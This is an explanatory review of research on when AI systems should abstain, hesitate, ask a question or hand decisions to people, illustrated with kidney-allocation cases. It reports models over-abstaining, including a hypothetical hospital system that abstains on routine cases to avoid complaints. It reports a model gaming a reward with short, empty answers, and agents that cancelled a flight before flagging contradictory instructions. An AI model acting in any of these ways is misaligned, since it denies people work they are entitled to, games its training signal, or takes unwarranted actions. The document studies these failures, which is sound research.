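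The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, with the ladder's length and all other details removed. s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths, and then picked one of the multiple-choice options anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for clear-cut correct answers biases them towards definite answers. Letting the models reason for longer generally lowered recall further. A later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that abstention improved when models were rewarded for shorter reasoning.

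AbstentionBench also covers subjective questions, including moral dilemmas, and expects models to abstain on the dilemmas that have no clear answer. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 73% on subjective questions, compared with 79% on questions with unknown answers and 53% on questions with false premises. Questions without a universally agreed answer were difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall.

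The 73% is hard to interpret because the benchmark defines abstaining broadly. A response to a subjective question counts as abstaining if it says there is no single objective answer or presents several perspectives. A model that sets out the case for each kidney patient gets the same mark as one that writes "I can't say", though only the first response would help a transplant committee. Another language model marks the responses, and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

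The models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small open models, some of them newer. On average, they leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions, even though signals inside the models separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. Some components in the earlier layers favoured answering, and later components counteracted them, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did. It also cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. At least in these models, much of the failure came from not making enough use of internal signals that a question was unanswerable.

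### Rewards that give credit for "I don't know"

Developers can also change the reward used in training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts documents retrieved from the web and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. A second term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which discourages it from abstaining on questions it used to answer correctly.

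They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. Of the PopQA questions it attempted, it now got 40.2% right, up from 22.3%. On GPQA, it got 60.9% of its attempts right, up from 49.4%. These figures and the published error rates give the following outcomes per 100 questions.

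| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. On GPQA, it gave about 5 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, it did as well as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

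The trained model still guesses too often to do well under a strict scoring rule. With a penalty of 3 for each error, it would score −62 on PopQA, while a model that always abstained would score 0. Training with the reward made the model abstain more often, but it did not use a confidence target, and the model's attempted answers on PopQA were wrong more often than right.

Binary RAR can also reward a model for saying too little. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty for drifting too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses, which earned the reward because they were unlikely to contradict a document.

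This weakness would be much worse on value questions. Documents can show that a claim about a patient's blood type is false, but not whether Patient A should get the kidney. A verdict for A, a verdict for B and an empty response would all earn a reward of 1, unless the search happened to return an article that took a side, in which case the reward would depend on who had written about the case.

### Ratings in place of an answer key

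When no answer key exists, developers often use preference ratings. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response raters pick. Depending on the raters' tastes, this can reward a firm verdict or an evasive answer.

Suppose 60% of raters would give a kidney to Patient A and the rest would give it to Patient B. One response gives a verdict for Patient A, and the other describes both sides and leaves the decision to a committee. If all of A's supporters prefer the verdict and all of B's supporters prefer the balanced response, the verdict wins 60% of the comparisons and training favours it. If a quarter of A's supporters also prefer the balanced response, the verdict wins only 45% and training favours the balanced response. If a quarter of a verdict's supporters always prefer balance, the verdict wins most comparisons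 only when more than two thirds of raters agree with it. The raters' preferences have in effect set a confidence target of 67%, without anyone considering how much a wrong decision would harm the patients.

Some evidence suggests that decisive answers get higher ratings. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of their model on quality ratings from another language model, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and they concluded that the ratings depended more on detail than on accuracy. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models tend to give one firm answer in kidney cases, which is consistent with a bias toward decisiveness. But Chen and colleagues' rater was a program judging factual answers, and people judging moral verdicts may have different preferences.

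Other evidence suggests that preference training can encourage abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues followed two models through successive stages of training and found that preference training raised average abstention recall from 43% to 53% in the smaller model and from 57% to 67% in the larger one. Further training on checkable answers lowered it by one or two points. Preference ratings did not punish abstention overall, at least for these models.

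Preference ratings may even make models abstain too much. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models abstained most readily on obscure facts and moral reasoning. Abstaining on obscure facts makes sense, because the models often lacked the answer. But they also abstained often on moral reasoning, where they were more accurate than on science and mathematics. They may have learned to abstain on moral questions regardless of difficulty, though the finding does not show whether preference ratings caused this.

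A developer can avoid depending on raters' tastes by adapting the confidence target. The instructions could read, "Answer only if you expect more than 75% of the panel to agree", and the examiner could score each verdict against the answer of one panel member drawn at random. With a penalty of 3, a verdict on a 60/40 case has an expected score of −0.6, and a verdict on a 90/10 case has +0.6. The system should therefore abstain on the first case and decide the second. As with training labels, using the majority verdict instead would remove the reason to abstain on the first case.

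### Catching a system that abstains too much

A system can also abstain so often that it is of little use. This is likely if the people who run it count complaints about its verdicts but ignore the delays and extra staff work its abstentions cause. Imagine that a hospital gives its system 1 point for each accepted verdict, takes away 10 for each complaint and gives 0 for abstaining. If one person in ten would object even to a widely accepted verdict, the expected score for deciding is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the system scores best by abstaining on routine cases as well as contested ones. Its record would then contain no complaints, and it would not show the delays or extra work.

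A test made up only of questions that call for abstention cannot detect needless abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues also measured needless abstention and found little of it in most of their models. But the benchmark ranks models mainly by recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains, so a system that always abstains would rank first with 100%. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how well models answer from supplied documents, found that a higher abstention rate did not necessarily make a model more useful.

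Paired questions are a more direct test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong one. When the right answer was included, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models.

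ChatGPT Astra was one of those two. It abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option and about 74% of those that had none, a rise of 11.1 points. The second figure is less impressive given the first. Some of the abstentions on questions that had a right option may have been honest, since the model may not have known the answers. An examiner could find out by requiring an answer, as Chen and colleagues did. If the forced answers were mostly right, the abstentions were needless.

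The same comparison shows whether making a model abstain more is worth the accuracy it loses on answerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about images. A stronger instruction to abstain raised its correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 1.2% to 41.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by one point. Replacing the single model with a chain of agents reduced accuracy more. When the systems also had to state their confidence, correct abstentions rose from 26.6% for the single model to 84.5% for the chain, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.7% to 38.0%.

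For value questions, a developer could write pairs of nearly identical cases, one that the system should decide and one that it should leave to a person. For example, in the first case a woman offers her brother a kidney without being asked, and in the second she offers it after their parents tell her they expect her to. The system earns a point only if it accepts the first offer and leaves the second to a person. A system that always abstains or always decides scores zero. One that abstains at random on a share r of cases gets at most r(1 − r) of the points, which is never more than 25%. If the developer scored the two cases separately, the system that always abstains would get half the points.

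Someone still has to assign the cases to groups. A developer could survey people, ask some of them twice, and put the cases with near-unanimous and stable answers in the group the system should decide. A case that splits people 75/25 could go in either group, depending on the penalty for abstaining. The pairs test whether a system abstains where people are divided, which is easier to establish than whether its verdicts are correct.

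Developers could also train a system on published pairs until it recognised them, so an examiner should keep some pairs private. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its factual questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers had trained their models on the public ones.

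## Testing whether a model hesitates over the right moral questions

Paired cases can show that a model decides one case and abstains on a nearly identical one. To judge a model across a wide range of moral questions, an examiner also has to find out which ones people hesitate over and check whether the model hesitates over the same ones. The overall abstention rate can't show this, because a model that abstains on one question in five may be choosing those questions at random.

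### Two error rates

A model hesitates if it declines to choose, hands the case over, or uses an option the test offers for avoiding the choice, such as a coin flip. Its needless hesitation rate is how often it hesitates on cases that people decide. Its missed hesitation rate is how often it decides cases that people hesitate over.

Suppose people hesitate over 20 of 100 cases, and two models each hesitate over 20. The first model hesitates over 16 of the same cases as people, so it misses 20% of their hesitations. It also hesitates needlessly on 4 of the other 80 cases, or 5%. The second model picks its 20 cases at random, so on average it misses 80% and hesitates needlessly on 20%. The two rates add up to 100% on average for any model that hesitates at random, however often it hesitates, so a total near 100% means the model isn't picking out the cases people find hard.

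"People hesitate" can mean that people disagree with each other or that each person is undecided. A survey that offers only A and B detects disagreement, but it has to offer a third answer to measure indecision. People's answers also vary from day to day, so an evaluation that asks each person only once will count some of that variation as the model's mistakes.

Most moral tests of language models evaluate the models' verdicts rather than whether they hesitate over the right questions. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as crowd or expert judgments. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

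### Nine models and the kidney cases

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models kidney cases from three earlier studies and compared their answers with those of the original human participants. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

In 14 cases that gave only each patient's age, drinking and dependents, the less popular patient received 17% of people's choices. The share was between 0.2% and 6% for the eight models with published figures. The researchers then tested the models on clear and contested cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study. On the clear cases, where more than 90% of people typically agreed, the models agreed too. In several contested cases, most models favoured the patient most people had passed over. For example, dependents or light drinking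 often did not outweigh serious crimes in the models' choices, and the models gave more weight than people did to the expected years of life gained.

When people split almost evenly between two patients, it is not much of a mistake in itself for a model to favour the one fewer people chose, but if it does so consistently, its answers hide how close the case was.

To test whether the models had only lacked a way to express doubt, Dickerson and colleagues added a third option, to flip a coin. People chose it at similar rates in most of the cases, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but far less often than people did. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with four other options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither deserves it, the two are too similar, and "I need more information". The wording affected how often Claude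 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash hesitated, but hesitation stayed rare with all four.

Training on human decisions made models hesitate more often, but usually not over the cases where people hesitated. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on 10 more from each person. Before training, none of the models expressed any indecision. Afterwards, a substantial share of their answers were coin flips, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, predicted 66% of people's answers, up from 45%. But the models decided more than 75% of the cases on which the person had flipped a coin, and more than 60% of the models' coin flips were on cases the person had decided.

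The 75% is a missed hesitation rate, but the 60% is a share of the models' hesitations, not of the cases people decided, so it is not a needless hesitation rate. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not fully teach the models when indecision is appropriate. These two figures are weaker evidence for that than they look, because the training inputs described the task and the two patients but not the person deciding. Suppose that 30% of people flip the coin on every case, and a model flips at the same rate. Over 1,000 answers, the people and the model each flip 300 times, but on average only 90 of those flips coincide. So even though the model matches the population perfectly, it misses 70% of people's flips, and 70% of its own fall where the person had decided, which looks no better than chance.

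A small neural network and a decision tree, both trained only on these decisions, predicted 67% and 64% of the answers, about as well as Qwen3-14B did. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from differences between people that no model could predict. A better test would be to put each case to many people, measure what share hesitate, and check whether the model hesitates more as that share rises.

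### Later tests point both ways

One way to compare a model with a divided population is to ask the model the same question many times. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgments of it, then takes the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the action acceptable. If 55% of people accept an action and the model always accepts it, the gap is 45 points. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) similarly compared 25 models with people on questions about how to behave in a described situation. Where people were divided, all 25 models were far more one-sided.

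A small gap does not prove that a model hesitates. A model that names Patient A 60% of the time and Patient B 40% of the time perfectly matches a population split 60/40, but each user still gets one firm verdict, chosen at random.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to the two error rates. It pairs each of 345 high-stakes dilemmas with descriptions of a character who holds particular values. In some descriptions the character endorses both sides equally, so the right answer to whether the character would find the action acceptable is "Ambiguous". In others the character sees both sides but gives priority to one, so the right answer is "Yes" or "No". The table converts four models' accuracy into error rates. The last column also counts answers that picked the wrong side, so it is an upper limit on needless hesitation.

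| Model | Decided although the character was torn | Wrong although the character had a priority |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 37.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87.5% | 3.0% |

No model did well on both. Within a family, models that reason at length mostly did worse on the torn characters, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the exception. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that training for reasoning reduced abstention. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek 3.1 often wrote that an action "might be acceptable" but then gave a definite answer. The task was clear enough that two people who knew nothing about the research answered 92.8% of a sample correctly.

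Models can also be too cautious where people are sure. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with online forum replies to people deciding whether to leave a relationship. The models fell furthest behind commenters in advising people to leave in the cases where commenters agreed most, such as abuse or discovered infidelity. The gap doubled from 0.17 to 0.34 as the agreement required to include a post rose from 50% to 80%. Some of this caution may be sensible, since a model sees only one side of the story and commenters are self-selected. But the difficulty of the cases does not explain why the models became more cautious relative to commenters as agreement rose.

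The most encouraging result comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices. The models answered 14 questions about each opinion's outlook, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three law-trained annotators had answered the same questions, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time on average.

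Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the three annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. Seven of the ten models disagreed with annotators most often by choosing "Hard to Say" when the annotator took a side.

Several differences could explain why these models looked so much better than the ones that judged the kidney cases. They are newer, and they had to report what a text expressed, which they could find evidence for in the text, rather than choose between two people. The difference in task cannot be the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues also asked about somebody else's view and most of their models failed. Zheng and colleagues' instructions may have mattered more. They told the models to choose "Hard to Say" only if the opinion held no relevant evidence, the evidence was balanced, or no tendency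 could reasonably be inferred, while Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip without saying when to use it.

The two studies also measured different things. A model can hesitate more as disagreement rises and still miss most of the hard cases, so a rising trend is easier to achieve than a low missed hesitation rate. And with three possible answers, the annotators can all differ only if one of them chose "Hard to Say". The models' extra hesitation on those questions may therefore reflect that annotator's indecision as much as the disagreement. Testing 2026 models on the kidney cases, with and without a rule for when to hesitate, would distinguish between some of these explanations.

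An examiner who lets models answer in their own words must also decide whether each answer hesitates. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a person and two language models sorted moral answers by whether they took a side and, if so, which one. When the person and a model both classified an answer as taking a side, they agreed on which side in all 91 cases for one model and 82 of 83 for the other. When non-committal answers were included, agreement fell to 88% and 78%, respectively. Both hesitation error rates depend on which answers are classified as non-committal, so an examiner should publish the sorting rule and check how much the results change with a different coder.

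### What a guarantee of agreement covers

A hospital might want a guarantee before it lets a model decide anything. Researchers have developed such guarantees for models that compare two pieces of text and pick the better one, a job developers often give to language models in place of human raters. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a procedure much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, with a sample of human choices as the labels. They start from a very strict confidence threshold and relax it until the upper bound on disagreement would exceed the limit. The guarantee has the form

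P(model agrees with human | model judges the case) ≥ 1 − α,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement and δ the chance that the human sample was misleading. If several people rated a pair, "human" means the majority.

To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues show the model a few past choices by one annotator and ask for its verdict, repeat this with other annotators' choices, and average the results. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, a chain of cheaper and stronger models judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. The chain also abstained on roughly the right pairs. On average, 82% of people shared the majority preference on the pairs it declined, compared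 with 90% on the pairs it judged. The difference is statistically significant but small, and people mostly agreed even on the declined pairs.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) obtains confidence from the model's own probabilities. It shows the model each pair of answers in both orders and averages the model's preference, so a model that favours whichever answer comes first ends up near 50% and abstains. It then chooses the loosest threshold that leaves at least one fewer error in the human sample than the limit allows. With a 10% limit and 100 accepted judgments, at most 9 may be wrong. This keeps the expected error rate within the limit if new cases resemble the sample, but any particular sample may still give a threshold that is too loose.

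Both guarantees limit only how often the model disagrees with the people who supplied the choices. If those people were a transplant committee, neither guarantee would limit how often the model and the committee make the same mistake. A hospital with a different committee would also have to set the threshold again.

The guarantee does not limit how often a model fails to hesitate when it should, either. Suppose a model decides 80 clear cases with 98% agreement and 20 contested ones with 60%. Its overall agreement is 90.4%, so it meets a 90% target although it does little better than chance on the contested cases. Majority labels would hide even these disagreements, as they do in training. Badshah and colleagues also leave out pairs that people rated as ties, because their method allows only two labels. On a value question, those may be the cases that a model ought to hand over.

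A related test, proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), has the same weakness. It compares a model with each human annotator in turn and checks which is closer to the remaining annotators. If the model does at least as well as half or more of the annotators, after allowing for the cost of human work, the researchers consider it justified to use the model instead. On divisive questions, a model can pass by always giving the majority answer, because individual dissenters are further from the group. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks.

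High agreement on verdicts can also hide different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the three best models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the models and annotators differed in the moral grounds they gave. Two judges who reach the same verdict on different grounds may disagree on a new case where those grounds support different verdicts, and a guarantee based on past cases would not cover such a case.

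### Hard choices that more information would not settle

All these methods treat hesitation as a sign of low confidence, but a model's confidence can be low either because people disagree or because the model lacks information about what people think. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separated these two causes for GPT-5.6 Terra, which had to predict how 100 annotators would label the relation between two sentences. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, although its prediction error was three times the unavoidable sampling error. Sending experts the items on which the model seemed to lack information removed 83% more error than sending the items with the highest total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

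Lail recommends asking experts about cases where the model is ignorant, not cases where the experts truly disagree, since more labels cannot remove disagreement. This is good advice for buying labels, but it is the wrong rule for abstaining on value judgments, because disagreement among people is one of the main reasons to let a person decide.

Chang's proposal concerns a third situation, in which the model has all the facts and predicts people's views perfectly, but the choice is still hard because the options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. Chang argues that humans face such choices all the time, so machines that share human values and choose for people should face them too. A machine should then flag the choice even if more information wouldn't help.

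Wang discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer. A hard choice need not involve disagreement either. Experts could agree that a choice is hard because they are all certain that no single set of weights for the competing values is correct. Some philosophers reject this and hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people merely cannot tell which. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) interprets hard choices politically, with the competing values belonging to different groups with unequal power. An examiner who accepts that interpretation would look for division between groups, while one who follows Chang would look for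 evidence of indecision within one person.

Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell such a choice from a tie. If two patients' claims are equal, any small advantage to one should decide the choice. Suppose someone cannot choose between patients A and B, and then learns that A would gain one more month of life than the case first stated. If they still cannot choose, the claims were not equal.

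The test works less well on a model's confidence score. Wang points out that a 50/50 split in a model's probabilities could come from equality, ignorance or incommensurability. If the model still abstains after one option is slightly improved, that rules out equality but not ignorance, because a model that was 50% sure A has the better claim might become 51% sure and go on abstaining. An examiner can reduce this problem by stating every relevant fact, so that any remaining doubt is about values. Philosophers disagree about whether that doubt is parity or ignorance of the right weights, and the model's behaviour alone will not settle the question.

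Wang sketches a system that would pass the test. It contains several scoring rules, each with different but permissible weights, and treats a choice as hard if the rules rank the options differently. Suppose Patient A would gain 12 years of life and has no dependents, while Patient B would gain 8 and has two. One rule counts each dependent as worth 1 year and another as worth 3, so B scores 10 on the first and 14 on the second. A scores 12 on both, so the first rule ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher. If A would gain 13 years, the rankings still differ. At 15 years, A ranks higher under both rules and the system can decide.

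The spread of the weights determines how often such a system hesitates. If the two rules valued a dependent at 1.9 and 2.1 years, B would score between 11.8 and 12.2, and one extra year for A would make both rules favor A. Somebody has to decide which weights are permissible, and that is itself a value judgment. Wang offers the design as a concept and has not tested it.

An examiner could still use the idea to measure a model that was built differently. The examiner would start with a case on which people hesitate, improve A's prospects in steps, and record how large the improvement has to be before most people choose A, then repeat the procedure with the model. If most people choose A only once it offers four extra years, but the model chooses it for one extra month, the model is treating a hard choice as a near tie. If the model still hesitates at ten extra years, it is hesitating needlessly.

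The available answers also affect the results. If Chang is right that nobody should settle a hard choice by tossing a coin, people who find two patients on a par may refuse the coin and name a patient, so a test that offers a coin toss as the only alternative to naming a patient would undercount hard choices. Dickerson and colleagues' options "too similar" and "I need more information" cover near ties and missing facts, but none of their options describes two patients whose claims differ in kind. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" option to a survey would help, because most people do not have the concept and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. The stepwise test avoids this problem because people only have to say whether they would now choose A.

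## Asking a question or handing over the decision

When a model correctly identifies a case it should not decide immediately, it can ask a clarifying question and then make the decision itself, or hand the decision to a human judge.

A patient offered an imperfect kidney can accept it now or wait for a better one. The hospital's software could send the patient a short message asking which they prefer, then respond to the offer on their behalf. Or it could pass the offer to a transplant coordinator, who phones the patient, talks through the options and decides with them. The message takes less of everyone's time, but it leaves the software to interpret the reply and act on it.

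### What an answer is worth

The value of information, a concept from decision theory, is the amount by which an answer can be expected to improve a decision. For a question q, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b).

V(b) is the expected payoff of the best action given the system's current beliefs b. Each possible answer y has probability p(y) and would change those beliefs to b_y. The system should ask if the expected gain from hearing the answer, Σ_y p(y)V(b_y) − V(b), exceeds the burden of asking.

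An answer is useful only if it changes which action is best, no matter how much it reveals about the person. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

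Suppose that for the kidney offer, the right choice is worth 10 points and the wrong one −10, and the software is 60% sure that the patient wants to accept. Accepting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Sending a message subtracts 1 point, and the reply matches what the patient wants 90% of the time, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. Handing the decision to the coordinator subtracts 4 points, and the coordinator errs 5% of the time, so handover is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 4 = 5. Asking has the highest expected value, so the software should ask.

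The 90% figure is for a patient who has a settled preference that nobody has asked about. If the patient is torn, a quick reply may match the choice they would make after proper thought only 65% of the time. Asking is then worth 2, which is no more than acting at once and less than handing over the decision.

| Reliability of the reply | Act now | Ask, then act | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 5 |
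| 80% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 65% | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 5 |

At 55%, accepting would still be the better choice even if the reply were "wait", so asking would be wasteful.

Handover is the best option for the torn patient only if the coordinator still errs just 5% of the time. If the coordinator identifies the patient's considered choice only 80% of the time, handover is also worth 2, and no option is better than acting at once. Handover therefore helps only if the coordinator offers something the message doesn't, such as an explanation of the risks or a day to think.

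Handover also becomes more attractive as a wrong judgment does more harm. If the right choice is worth S and the wrong one −S, asking a 90% reliable question is worth 0.8S − 1 and handover is worth 0.9S − 4. Handover is therefore better whenever S is above 30, even for a patient who has clear preferences.

The software can also combine the two steps. At 80% reliability, asking and handing over each have an expected payoff of 5. If the software asks first, accepts the kidney when the patient says "accept", and hands the decision to the coordinator when the patient says "wait", the expected payoff is 5.2. This works because a reply that contradicts the software's first guess leaves it less certain than a reply that confirms it.

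### Assistants that calculate whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to candidate questions and estimates how well the best action would do after each reply. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting immediately.

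One test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. An earlier model fine-tuned for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

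The examples account for about half of REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned model. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as always asking, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions of users who could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction supplies the same information. This is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected later, as with an omelette, but not for a decision like a transplant. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions in this test when they had more time to reason, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training for reasoning reduces abstention.

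Dong and colleagues, who published their framework in January 2026, tested the same idea on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, but the penalty per question was the same, so the agent kept questioning a patient for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

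The method did worse when the penalty for asking was large. At the largest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should on average do at least as well as never asking, because it can always choose not to ask. This result suggests that the model's probabilities overstated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

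Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. Pranav and colleagues also trained a small model on simulated users, but tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person had to get the assistant to produce an image matching a reference picture. The trained model produced better matches than the untrained one, with significantly fewer questions and in less time.

In each of these tests, the right answer existed before the assistant asked. The simulated cook's customer had a written list of preferences, and Pranav and colleagues' participants had a picture to match. The results support asking when a person has a clear wish that the system hasn't heard. They don't show how well these methods work with someone who is torn. A method that overestimates the reliability of that person's reply will ask a question when it should hand over the decision.

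### Needless questions and missed ones

A system can sometimes tell that a question is pointless without using probabilities. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, consider a group choosing an apartment when one of the group's preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the agent should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the agent should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, no answer about preferences will help, and the agent should propose relaxing one of those limits.

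The same rule applies when the group's objective is unknown. If one option is acceptable under every objective the group might adopt, the agent should take it. This resembles Wang's proposed test for hard choices, in which a system decides only when every permissible weighting of the competing values leads to the same choice.

Li and colleagues turned the rule into 4,320 problems about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. Half call for action and half for a question or a relaxed constraint, and a program calculates the right response to each. GPT-6-Astra chose correctly on 92.6% of them. It erred on 14% of the problems that called for action and on less than 1% of the others. Claude-5-Sonnet erred on 22% and 4%, respectively.

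Clearer instructions improved GPT-6-Astra's results. On half of the problems, it handled both members of a matched pair correctly 86% of the time with the original instructions, 89% when the instructions spelled out what each type of response had to contain, and 95% when it also had to supply evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. A developer could similarly require a hospital's system to list what it would do after each possible reply before it sends a patient a question. If it would do the same thing after every reply, the question is unnecessary.

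Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found the opposite bias. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments, such as travel booking and file management. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other version means it should refuse or ask. The change might be a missing detail, a contradictory instruction, a broken tool or a risk that appears only partway through the work. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs.

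Differences between the models may explain part of the contrast, since GPT-6-Astra is newer than any model in AgentAbstain. The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues name the possible responses in the prompt and give the model all the relevant facts, which draws attention to the option of asking. An agent in AgentAbstain has to notice a problem while doing something else. Software that handles kidney offers would face both situations, so a developer should test for both errors.

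AgentAbstain also tests whether agents are more careful when their actions change something. They should be, because the value of information rises with the harm a wrong action can do. Yet the models declined about as often when a task would alter data or send a message (63.0%) as when it only required a report (62.0%). Some models acted before raising the problem. For example, seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

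Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct on AgentAbstain, so a high score doesn't show that a model can choose between asking a question and handing over the decision. They describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a checkpoint stops an agent's action if the request is unclear, something needs verification or the agent lacks authority. Depending on the problem, the checkpoint then sends the case for clarification, for a limited check or to a person.

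### Which value doubts a question can settle

Doubts about values call for different remedies too.

| Source of the doubt | Example | What a question can settle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about what a person wants | Nobody has asked the patient about imperfect kidneys | All of it, if the patient has a settled view | Ask |
| Conflict within one person's values | The patient wants to leave dialysis soon and also wants a kidney that lasts | Which way the patient leans today | Return the decision to the patient, with time and advice |
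| Conflict between people | Patients A and B both need the kidney | Whether their wishes really conflict | Use a committee or an agreed rule |
| Lack of authority | Parents want their daughter to donate | Who is entitled to decide | Hand over to that person or body |

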